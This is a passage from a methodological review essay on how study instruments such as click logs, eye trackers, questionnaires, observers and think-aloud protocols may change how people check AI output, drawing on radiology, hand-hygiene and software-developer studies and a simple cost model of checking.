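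Active logging can reduce or increase checking. If a participant takes 20 seconds to look at a source and another 15 to record it, each check takes 75% longer, so she may do fewer. But an empty field labelled "sources consulted" also reminds her that she is supposed to consult some, so she may do more. She may also make a few quick checks without recording them, in which case the log would undercount her checks as well as affect how many she makes.

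Sensors can make people feel watched. The set-up can remind them of this, for example when they follow a dot around the screen to calibrate an eye tracker and realise that someone is interested in where they look. Sensors can also be uncomfortable, and they restrict who can take part, for example when an eye tracker doesn't fit over prescription glasses.

### Mouselab and the cost of opening a box

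Psychologists who study decisions often use Mouselab, a program that hides information until people ask for it. A participant choosing an apartment might see a grid of closed boxes, with a column for each apartment and a row for each feature, such as rent or size. To read a box, she has to move the pointer to it or click on it, and in many versions it closes when she moves on. The software records which boxes she opens, in what order and for how long.

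In 1996, researchers compared Mouselab with an eye tracker as people chose between apartments and between gambles. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including which options people chose. People took longer to acquire information with Mouselab, so they tended to search more systematically.

A likely reason is that moving a hand takes longer than moving the eyes. Someone who can see the whole grid can glance back at a rent she has half forgotten. With Mouselab she has to find and reopen the box, so it makes sense to work through the grid in order and try to remember what she reads. A researcher who had only the Mouselab record could wrongly conclude that people are orderly decision-makers, when the program had made disorderly searching too slow.

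Mouselab can also miss some thinking, because people can keep a number in mind and compare it with others while the pointer stays still. The time a box is open is therefore only a rough measure of how much attention someone pays to its contents.

### Hiding an AI's sources behind a click

The same problem arises when researchers want to count how often people check an AI's sources. If the source text appears beside the answer, participants can read it without clicking, so the click log does not record the check. If they have to press a button to see the text, the software can count every opening exactly, but checking then takes an extra step.

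In an invented example, a participant judges ten AI answers. She would spend at most roughly 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20 seconds looking at their respective sources. A look takes 2 seconds when the text is visible, so she looks at nine of the ten sources. Hiding the text adds 3 seconds, for a total of 5, so she opens only five sources. The log correctly records five openings, but R for sources consulted is −4.

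The four looks she gave up were quick glances at sources for answers she thought hardly worth checking. She loses little if the AI tends to be wrong where she is suspicious, but if its mistakes look right, those glances may have been her only chance to notice them.

Hiding the text could also increase checking. A button marked "View evidence" may remind a participant that there is evidence to view, and a row of closed boxes may make her think she is meant to open them all. Once she has opened a source, she may read it more thoroughly than if it had already been on the screen, much as people searched more systematically with Mouselab.

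Studies of AI users give only a rough idea of how much this effort matters. In Warren and colleagues' online study, most participants opened both evidence documents on their screen for every claim, while in Kim and colleagues' study, most never clicked a link to a source. But the studies differed in too many other ways to show how much of this gap was due to effort.

If every participant has to click, a comparison between two versions of an AI can still be fair. It becomes misleading when the effort of clicking discourages checking more in one version than in the other. For example, an explanation may satisfy people just enough that they don't click, though they would still have glanced at a visible source. The researcher would then overestimate how much the explanation reduces checking.

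### Knowing that someone is recording your gaze

An eye tracker avoids this problem because the source can stay in view. But people may change where they look when they know someone is recording their gaze.

In 2011, Risko and Kingstone tested whether wearing an eye tracker changes where people look. Wong and Stephen describe the study in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*. Twenty-four students did an unrelated computer task alone in a room with a swimsuit calendar on the wall. Half wore an eye tracker, while a hidden camera recorded where the others looked. Those with the tracker were less likely to look at the calendar. In a second experiment, the researchers told some students that their tracker was off, and these students behaved much like students without one. Believing that their gaze was being recorded apparently affected students more than the feel of the device.

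Nasiopoulos, Risko and colleagues (2014), in *Wearable computing*, tested how long the effect lasts. Their 82 participants spent five minutes walking around a building counting colored squares, then six minutes on a computer task in the room with the calendar. The experimenter then left them waiting for one minute while a hidden camera recorded whether they looked at the calendar.

| Group | Tracker during the walk | Tracker in the calendar room | Looked at the calendar |
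|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | No | No | 85% |
| Tracker for the second part | No | Yes | 45% |
| Tracker throughout | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Tracker throughout, recalibrated after the walk | Yes | Yes | 45% |

People who had worn the tracker since the start looked at the calendar almost as often as people who had never worn one. Recalibrating the tracker brought the effect back. Nasiopoulos and colleagues conclude that people had stopped thinking about the tracker but still cared about it, since a reminder changed their behavior again.

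The researchers estimated that the effect disappeared in less than ten minutes, but the two tasks alone took about 11. People who put the tracker on after the walk had worn it for six minutes when the waiting period began, and more than half of them still avoided the calendar. Either six minutes was too short, or the walk distracted people from the tracker more than time alone would have. The effect may also have shrunk without disappearing, which would be hard to detect with about 20 people in each group. The difference between wearing the tracker throughout and never wearing it was 5 points, with a 95% range from about 18 points in the opposite direction to 28 in the same direction.

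This is a reason for studies of AI checking to give participants an absorbing task between calibration and the first answer that counts, and to avoid recalibrating between answers. However, many people would be embarrassed to be seen staring at a swimsuit calendar, while few would be embarrassed to be seen reading a source. Awareness of the tracker should therefore make people look at sources more, if it has any effect, though the calendar experiments did not test this.

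Wong and Stephen tested less provocative material. Their 63 students in Malaysia watched short videos of people, then videos of objects such as a bouncing ball, and then had to say whether they had seen each person they were shown before. Fake "eye gaze cameras" sat on top of the monitor. The researchers told half the students that the cameras were recording their gaze and the other half that they were not. An eye tracker built into the monitor recorded everyone, so the researchers could compare the two groups' gaze.

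Students who believed the cameras were on looked less at people's bodies. They also looked less at women's eyes and more at their mouths. The researchers link this to norms against staring and prolonged eye contact. The evidence for each difference is modest because the researchers ran many tests and several results only just reached significance. The groups did not differ in how they looked at objects.

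The two groups also did not differ significantly in how well they recognized people. Those who thought the cameras were on were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the others, and the 95% range for the difference was about −2 to +4.5 points. Gaze may therefore change without noticeably affecting accuracy.

In a study of checking, people who know that an eye tracker is recording them may read AI output differently, because they may feel they will be judged on whether they look at a link to a source. This could happen even though a page of AI output looks more like an object than a person, since there is no rule about how to look at an object such as a bouncing ball.

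### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used many of these instruments at once in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent that edited the code directly. Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and what was in front of them, and a watch that recorded physiological signals. The researchers also recorded their screens, keystrokes and cursor movements.

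Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible defect for another and code with a silent defect for the third. Visible defects made the built-in tests fail, but silent defects did not. For example, one silent defect made the agent's billing code ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The instructions warned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

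After every task, participants completed a workload questionnaire and rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions and how confident they were in the solution. Between rounds, they saw the results for their first three solutions. The table shows how far they got on the silent-defect tasks.

| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 (91.7%) | 32 (91.4%) |
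| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 (50.0%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 (41.7%) | 20 (57.1%) |
| Recognized the defect | 11 (30.6%) | 19 (54.3%) |
| Fixed the defect | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

A log that recorded only whether someone did an extra check would have shown no change between rounds, although the share of defects fixed nearly doubled. Dissanayake and colleagues think participants targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger, because the increases in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically significant, while the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not.

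The researchers could tell a useful check from a routine one only by reading participants' messages to the agent and the code they ran. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time. Software can count test runs exactly, but a person still has to judge whether a test could have revealed the defect.

### What the sensors and logs revealed

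Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. The longer average includes time spent fixing the defect, so an extra five minutes would not necessarily have helped those who didn't fix it.

When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62.2% of the task without typing, compared with 42.5% when they did not fix it. Multiplying these shares by the average task times gives roughly 6.7 and 2.5 minutes, so most of the additional time passed without typing. Participants may have been reading the code or working out what could go wrong, though they may also have been waiting for the agent to reply. A researcher who equates activity with checking could mistake the most careful part of the work for idleness. In a think-aloud study, the researcher would also remind participants to keep talking during these pauses.

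Gaze was a less reliable guide to whether participants fixed a defect. Across all the silent-defect tasks, they made fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, 147 compared with 167. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The overall difference may therefore have more to do with which people tended to succeed than with what they did when they succeeded.

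The watch's measurements did not distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones. Physiological arousal declined over the session, which Dissanayake and colleagues attribute to people settling into the study. That would fit the idea that participants gradually stop thinking about the equipment, although tiredness or boredom might cause a similar decline.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to do so. Their thoroughness ratings were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others, but when the same person rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often.

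### Did the instruments change how the programmers checked?

All 36 participants used the same instruments, so the study cannot show how they would have checked the code without them. Its limitations section lists the short tasks, planted defects and controlled agent as possible influences on how people inspected the code, but does not cover the glasses, recordings or ratings.

Comparing the two rounds removes the instruments' effect only if that effect was the same in both. The share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, an increase of 23.6 percentage points. If the instruments added 10 points in each round, the increase would have been the same without them. But if awareness of the glasses added 10 points in round one and had worn off by round two, the increase without the instruments would have been 33.6 points. If repeated questions about thoroughness added 10 points only in round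 two, it would have been 13.6 points.

The questions are a more plausible cause of the improvement than the glasses. Participants put on and calibrated the glasses before two practice tasks, so they had time to stop thinking about them. But by the start of round two, they had been asked three times how thoroughly they had checked. They had also seen their results, which one participant said made him suspect "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

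The task order provides a partial test of whether the questions affected checking. The researchers varied the order, so some people encountered their first silent defect before rating their thoroughness on any main task, while others encountered it after one correct task and one set of ratings. If the questions made people check more, the second group should have caught more defects. But practice could produce the same result, and the groups would be very small.

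The study also suggests that the effect of a reminder can fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, a question about thoroughness might also make people more careful with the next AI answer but not with later ones. Asking it after every answer would then renew the effect each time.

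The equipment also affected who took part. Participants had to be able to work comfortably in the smart glasses without prescription glasses, which ruled out some people. The researchers excluded another two people because of application or recording failures. Neither restriction is obviously connected with careful checking, but similar restrictions in a study of how older people use health chatbots could exclude many of the people it was meant to describe.

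### A questionnaire and a fact-checking task

A researcher who mainly wants to know which people check carefully may not need a sensor. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) present a 13-item questionnaire about people's tendency to verify AI output, learn how AI models work and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. They developed and tested it in six studies with 1,341 participants in total.

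In the last of these studies, participants did a fact-checking task with a chatbot based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. People with higher questionnaire scores verified information more often and in more varied ways, and judged more accurately whether it was true. Because a task like this has a right answer, researchers can score accuracy without knowing where participants looked. But they can't determine from the score how a participant reached the answer, so they may mistake good guessing for checking.

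The questionnaire could also cause reactivity. A participant who has just answered questions about verifying AI output may guess the purpose of the next task and check more than usual. If she fills it in after the task, she may describe herself as careful because she has just been checking. Lau and colleagues found that scores were reliable when people retook the questionnaire, so it is reasonable to give the questionnaire and the task on different days. Even then, researchers would need to avoid mentioning the questionnaire when they introduce the task.

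## Laboratory checking compared with checking at work

People do not always check more carefully in a study than at work. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) less accurately in the laboratory than in the clinic. In another, they missed less than half as many cancers in the laboratory as in the clinic. These results are hard to interpret because moving a task from work to a laboratory changes several things at once.

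| What changes | In a typical study | At work | How the study could affect checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being watched | A researcher or recorder is present throughout | Colleagues look now and then | More checks that an observer can see |
| How common errors are | Often a quarter to a half of cases | Often rare | More suspicion |
| Cost of a miss | Usually nothing | A harmed patient or a broken product | Less effort |
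| Time pressure | The session sets the pace | Deadlines and interruptions set it | More or less checking |
| Length of exposure | An hour or two | Months or years | Less boredom, but less time to learn where errors occur |
| Knowing the purpose | People know they are in a study and may guess why | People are just doing their jobs | A search for planted errors |

Some of these changes encourage checking and others discourage it, so the average amount of checking in a study can match that in ordinary work simply because two distortions cancel out.

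### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read screening mammograms. Each radiologist read some that he or she had previously read in the clinic and others that none of the nine had read there. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions in the experiment about which women to recall for further tests with the original decisions in the clinic. They measured sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recall, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall.

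The radiologists performed better in the clinic (p = .035), and their results there varied less between readers. Both sensitivity and specificity were higher in the clinic. If the radiologists had only been more reluctant to recall women in the laboratory, sensitivity should have fallen there but specificity should have risen.

Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found three studies, including the one by Gur and colleagues, that compared laboratory readings of medical images with readings in normal practice. In all three, readers performed better in normal practice. In one study, of ultrasound images of cancers, the gap narrowed when the laboratory readers received the patients' clinical information.

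Boone and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poorer laboratory results. No patient depends on a decision made for research, and radiologists often do this extra reading at unsocial hours. Knowing they are in a study may also affect them, but the reviewers found no research that tested this separately.

A later study found the opposite. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) had ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms that they had previously read at work. Their median performance was higher in the tests than in their original reports, apparently because they found more cancers, although the change in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues note that in two earlier studies where readers performed better in the clinic, the clinic readers had computer-aided diagnosis or extra images that were missing from the test.

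But the way Soh and colleagues chose the mammograms could have produced some of the improvement. For each reader, they aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that she had missed, which set her clinical sensitivity for these cancers at about 50%. If a reader has an 80% chance of finding each of these cancers on any reading, she will find about 16 of the 20 the second time, even if she is no more careful than before.

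Where people take a test seems to matter little. Soh and colleagues had some readers take the test both at their usual workplace and in a laboratory, and the readers' decisions agreed with their original reports about equally well in both places. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no significant overall difference. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a place, but the result suggests that giving people a test at their own desks does not recreate their ordinary work.

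### When errors are rare

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognizing an added case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

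| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic.

Frequent errors can make people more careful even if nobody is watching, because the same clue is stronger evidence of an error when errors are common. Imagine an office worker who notices a suspiciously exact figure in an AI answer. Such figures appear in 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all the AI's answers are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is

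(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%.

If only 1% of the AI's answers are wrong, the chance that the figure is wrong is about 6%. Suppose checking takes her two minutes and an undetected error would lose her 20 minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 10%, so she should check in the first case and move on in the second. A researcher who plants errors in half the answers would see her check a figure that she would sensibly ignore at work.

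Laboratory experiments that vary only how often targets appear show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. One proposed explanation is that people get into the habit of answering "no" and sometimes do so by mistake. Someone who accepts one correct AI answer after another could likewise accept a wrong one out of habit.

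Readers of medical scans can become more willing to report a problem without getting better at telling problems from harmless cases. Boone and colleagues describe an experiment in which sensitivity to blood clots in the lungs rose from 60% to 75% when the share of abnormal cases rose from 20% to 60%. In another experiment, raising the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 28% had no significant effect on a measure of how well readers told normal from abnormal cases. The two results are compatible because that measure combines performance at every level of caution. It can stay the same while readers miss fewer problems and raise more false alarms.

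In Evans and colleagues' experiment, greater willingness to report cancer may not explain the whole improvement. A standard model of detection assumes that signs of cancer follow bell curves with the same spread in healthy and cancerous cases. Under that model, a greater willingness that raised false alarms from 20% to 27% should also have raised the share of cancers found from 70% to about 77%. The radiologists found 88%. Chance could account for the difference, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists may also have tried harder because they knew they were taking a test. Evans and colleagues consider extra effort unlikely because they expect real patients to motivate radiologists more than a test does.

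Studies of AI checking often make errors common as well. The AI was wrong half the time in Kim and colleagues' online study, and two-thirds of the programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect. Participants who notice this will probably check more than they would with an AI that is rarely wrong. Comparing people who think aloud with people who work silently is still fair if both groups see the same number of errors. However, thinking aloud may make people who already expect mistakes only slightly more cautious, while it might have a larger effect on people who have stopped looking for them.

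### Raising the cost of a mistake

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people rely on AI more sensibly when mistakes appear to matter. His 52 online participants looked at invented X-rays of block-shaped creatures and decided which creatures had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 of the 40.

Johnson told the low-stakes group of 24 people that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the high-stakes group of 28 that the disease was life-threatening and that they would receive £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. In the end, everyone received £4.50.

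People in the raised-stakes group took longer to decide when they had the AI's help, but were no more accurate. They also gave the wrong diagnosis more often when the AI was wrong. Johnson had expected higher stakes to improve accuracy and reduce overreliance. One explanation he offers is that the images left people unsure of their own judgment, so they deferred to the AI under pressure.

In the low-stakes group, people who had correctly disagreed with the AI were more likely to keep their answer if they took longer. Each standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds by 3.09. Raised stakes multiplied this odds ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1. Johnson concludes that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but his estimates fit better with extra time no longer helping them.

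Johnson changed the money, the accuracy target and the story about the disease together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Participants also had little to consult if they doubted the AI, as in Almog's experiments, so higher stakes might still improve accuracy at work, where people can look things up.

### Hand cleaning when an auditor is in sight

Hospitals provide a better test of observation at work, because auditors come and go while patients, risks and the job stay much the same. Hand cleaning also resembles a quick check of an AI answer, because it takes a few seconds, people often skip it, and they rarely notice any consequence when they do.

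*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) reports an eight-month study of two organ transplant units. An electronic system recorded each use of soap or hand rub and tracked the auditors' movements, so the researchers could compare the use of dispensers within an auditor's sight with the use of those out of sight.

| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
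|---|---|
| Visible to an auditor | 3.75 |
| Not visible to an auditor at the same time | 1.48 |
| The visible dispensers, one week earlier | 1.07 |

Use was also higher than in the one to five minutes before an auditor arrived, when the rate was 1.50. This makes it less likely that auditors chose places that were already busy. The data cannot rule out that they arrived just as activity increased, because the system counted uses and not the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. Use did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, so the effect seems to have been limited to places where an auditor could see.

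*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports hand cleaning in a Brazilian intensive care unit as a percentage of the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. In one phase of the study, human observers recorded a rate of 64.7%, and an electronic system recorded 70.6% over the same periods. When no human observer was present, the electronic system recorded only 40.3%. Staff were under electronic observation all the time, so the higher rate was evidently due to the human observer's presence.

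These studies isolate the effect of an observer's presence better than the radiology comparisons do, although the researchers did not assign auditors at random. They also give unusually direct evidence of that effect, which, according to the McCambridge review, varies too much between studies to sum up in one estimate. But they measured how often people cleaned their hands, not how well, just as a click log records that someone opened a source but not whether she read it.

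According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the size of the effect of being observed on hand hygiene depends on how many opportunities people have to clean their hands, how rarely they normally do so and how easy it is. If the same holds for AI use, observation should affect quick, frequently skipped checks, such as opening a link, more than long ones, such as redoing an analysis.

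### Do people get used to being observed?

Researchers often hope that participants will forget about the camera after a while. *Updates and future directions* lists habituation, or getting used to being observed, as one way to reduce the effect of observation. To find out whether it works, researchers have to check whether people's behavior returns to normal while they are still being observed, not after the observer leaves.

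In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues used electronic dispensers to count hand cleaning on two transplant wards during and after hour-long visits by auditors, who observed openly. In the room closest to the auditor, staff cleaned their hands 9.86 times an hour, about 2.5 times the usual rate of 3.98. The increase was smaller farther away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. A researcher who sits with an office worker for a morning should therefore not assume that the worker will check AI answers as carefully in the afternoon.

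The effect can also recur each time an observer returns. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* reports that human audits on a surgical ward overstated compliance by an average of 32 percentage points in 2014 and 31 points in 2015. Staff apparently did not get used to the audits over the two years, and each visit may have served as a new reminder. But they had little chance to get used to them, because auditors recorded an average of only 255 occasions per quarter, while the automated system recorded about 147,000.

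Recalibration had a similar effect in the eye-tracking experiment by Nasiopoulos and colleagues. These findings suggest that people may get used to a recorder running in the background, but are less likely to get used to a researcher who joins a call once a week. However, none of the studies followed people checking AI output, and an observer who comments on their work might keep them alert for longer.

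### Developers who recorded their screens

One trial did record people using AI in their own work for months. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers, paid $150 an hour, worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had saved them time.

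Developers typically recorded their screens, so the researchers could see how the developers spent their time and whether they obeyed the ban on AI, which they broke in 3 of 54 recordings. Developers also kept records of their work, and some used an unfamiliar code editor. They broadly reported that these changes did not significantly inconvenience or affect them. However, people cannot easily tell whether they would have read a piece of code less carefully without a recording, and the trial had no unrecorded group.

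Becker and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the study may have changed the developers' behavior. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI too much, though the researchers found no clear sign that this explained the slowdown. This kind of reactivity is the opposite of what Almog's experiments found, where people used AI less when someone could see how much they relied on it. Participants in a study of what AI can do may feel that they ought to give it a chance.

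Recording might also have lengthened the tasks with AI by making developers check AI code more carefully. But this could explain only part of the slowdown. In the analyzed recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when AI was allowed. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Even if recording had caused all of this work, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes without recording.

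Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. They had good reason to be careful even outside a study, because another developer typically reviewed their finished work before it became part of the project, so their answer may not have been an attempt to please a researcher. For people in such jobs, working under some scrutiny would be more realistic than working completely unobserved.

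### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. METR (2026) explained in February why the results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. METR did not name screen recording as a reason.

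This is selection rather than reactivity, and here it affects which tasks enter the study as well as which people do. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI would cut five of them from ten hours each to four, and would make no difference to the other five, which take four hours each. The total would fall from 70 hours to 40. But if she keeps the first five out of the study to avoid doing them without AI, the researchers will find that AI saves no time.

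In the follow-up, METR estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both ranges of uncertainty included no change. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were likely those that gained most from AI.

The same selection could affect a study of checking. Developers who refuse to work without AI may be the ones who accept its output most readily. If so, the remaining participants would look more careful than developers in general. The developers who refuse could also be experienced users who have learned where AI goes wrong. METR did not measure checking, so its account cannot show which is more likely.

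METR also had a dropout problem, similar to the one in MeasuringU's think-aloud studies. After random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they ran several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. A researcher timing their checking would have the same trouble, since a developer may look at an agent's output for a minute, switch to something else and come back later.

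METR is considering several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade more developers to accept periods without AI. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from withholding their own, but they would have less reason to care about an error in code they will never use. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would prevent them from avoiding particular tasks, though METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part. Observing developers as they normally work would include those who refuse to give up AI, but would provide no randomly assigned group for comparison.

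## Whether the evidence carries over to AI checking, and how to test it

In most experiments on thinking aloud, people had to complete a task and researchers scored their answers. People who use a chatbot at work can skip checking its output, and researchers want to know whether they do. The central dispute is therefore whether a research method that barely affects how well people do a required task might still affect whether they do an optional one.

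No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to think aloud or work silently while they decided whether to check AI output. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that Othello players who explained their reasoning to a chatbot tended to play better alone later. Writing more does not explain this correlation, which stayed between 0.29 and 0.35 when the researchers controlled for the number or length of messages. The amount of writing had no significant link with later play once they controlled for reasoning. These results are correlational, so they don't show that explaining their reasoning improved the players' later play.

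Research on reading suggests why a study's set-up might change how much optional effort people make. In *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, Van den Broek (2026) distinguishes what readers do automatically, such as recalling related ideas, from what takes deliberate effort, such as judging whether a source is trustworthy. How much deliberate effort readers make depends partly on their goal. Students who read factual texts to study drew more explanatory inferences than students who read for entertainment. A research session could similarly lead someone to study a chatbot's answer that she would have skimmed at home. These experiments can't show whether thinking aloud has that effect, because all the students did it.

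### A model of the decision to check

A simple model treats checking as a choice between costs. A person checks an AI answer when

p × L + A > c

where p is the chance she gives to the answer being wrong, L is what a missed error would cost her, A is the embarrassment she would feel if an observer saw her skip the check, and c is the cost of checking. All the costs are in minutes, so A is the number of minutes she would give up to avoid the embarrassment.

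Suppose an office worker thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. She would lose 10 minutes if she missed an error, and a check takes 1 minute. If she is alone, A is zero and p × L is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so she doesn't check. If a researcher is watching and A is 0.6, the total is 1.1, so she checks, even though the answer is no more likely to be wrong. The researcher's presence lowers her threshold for checking from a 10% chance of error to 4%.

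People don't do this sum in their heads, and the model assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only 60% of errors, its expected benefit falls from 0.5 minutes to 0.3, and she checks only if A exceeds 0.7. The model is still useful because it separates several ways a study could change checking.

| Feature of the study | Term it might change | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
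| Talking while reading a source | c rises if talking slows the reading | Less |
| Questions about reasons or confidence | p rises if she notices grounds for doubt | More |
| A researcher who can see which sources she opens | A rises | More |
| Source text hidden behind a button | c rises | Less |
| Errors in half of the answers | p rises once she notices | More |
| An invented task with no consequences | L falls | Less |

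The wording of think-aloud instructions can also affect p. Warren and colleagues asked participants to describe their thoughts while reading, "for example if something is unclear or confusing". A participant who follows that example may look for confusing passages and find reasons for doubt she would otherwise have missed.

For *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had used an AI tool to draw up shortlists, and some of the participants' remarks fit the model. One said they might choose films "without thinking too much" but would want to think harder about awarding a grant of thousands of pounds, which corresponds to a higher L. Another thought it important to "double check" AI suggestions on tasks their "boss might see". That sounds like A, although a mistake the boss sees may also have worse consequences. Both participants described how they thought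 they would behave, which may differ from what they do.

### The reply from defenders of plain think-aloud

People who think plain speech is harmless can accept this model and still expect no effect from speaking. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, a participant who says her thoughts aloud gains no new information, so she has no reason to revise p or L. Embarrassment comes from having a listener, which researchers can avoid by letting her talk alone to a recorder.

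They can also point out that effort is optional in puzzles, where people can recheck their arithmetic or settle for the first answer that comes to mind. If thinking aloud generally made people try harder, it should have improved their performance. In the 2011 meta-analysis, people who explained themselves outperformed silent controls, but people who only thought aloud did not on average.

This is a strong reply, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that defenders accept that speech can slow people down. If talking makes it 20% slower to read a source, the time needed to check, c, rises from 1 minute to 1.2. For someone who sees an 11% chance of error, the expected benefit of checking is 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 minutes, so she would check in silence but not while thinking aloud. Plain speech could therefore reduce checking without changing what she believes about the answer.

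The other weakness is that accuracy may hardly change when checking does. Imagine an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and a user who accepts every answer she doesn't check. Her checks correct 80% of the errors they cover. If thinking aloud makes her check 45% of answers instead of 20%, her accuracy rises by only

0.25 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.01,

or from 95.8% to 96.8%. An experiment that scored only accuracy would almost certainly miss this, although she now checks more than twice as often.

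Van den Broek describes a real case in which test scores did not show a difference in how children processed a text. Some struggling readers mostly repeated or paraphrased each sentence, while others added explanations, often wrong, from their own knowledge. The two groups did equally badly on recall and comprehension questions.

Russo and colleagues' result for gambles is only weak evidence that thinking aloud can increase effort, because it comes from one task in a small experiment. The existing evidence therefore doesn't show whether plain think-aloud affects optional checking, and there are plausible arguments on both sides.

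### When every group uses the same instrument

Think-aloud may distort a comparison even if everyone does it, though researchers often assume it can't. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among people who think aloud, but designers usually want to know how a feature will affect people who work silently, and that effect may be different.

In this invented example, researchers test a warning that is meant to help people find AI errors. The figures are detection rates.

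| | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Think-aloud | 58% | 62% | +4 points |
| Reactivity (R) | +18 points | +7 points | −11 points |

A study in which everyone thought aloud would correctly find an effect of 4 points for people thinking aloud. The researchers might then abandon a warning that would have helped silent users by 15 points. When the effect of a treatment depends on the instrument, statisticians call it an instrument-by-treatment interaction. Using the same instrument in both groups removes its influence on the comparison only if R is the same with and without the warning.

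The interaction can also make a feature look better than it is. In the model, let the warning raise p from 5% to 7%, so that p × L rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and let a watched think-aloud session add an A of 0.4. The result depends on how long a check takes:

- If a check takes 0.6 minutes, the warning is enough to make a person check in silence. In the session she would check even without it, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the warning seems to do nothing.
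- If a check takes 1 minute, neither the warning nor the session is enough alone. Together they give 1.1 and she checks, so the warning seems to work in the session but would fail at home.

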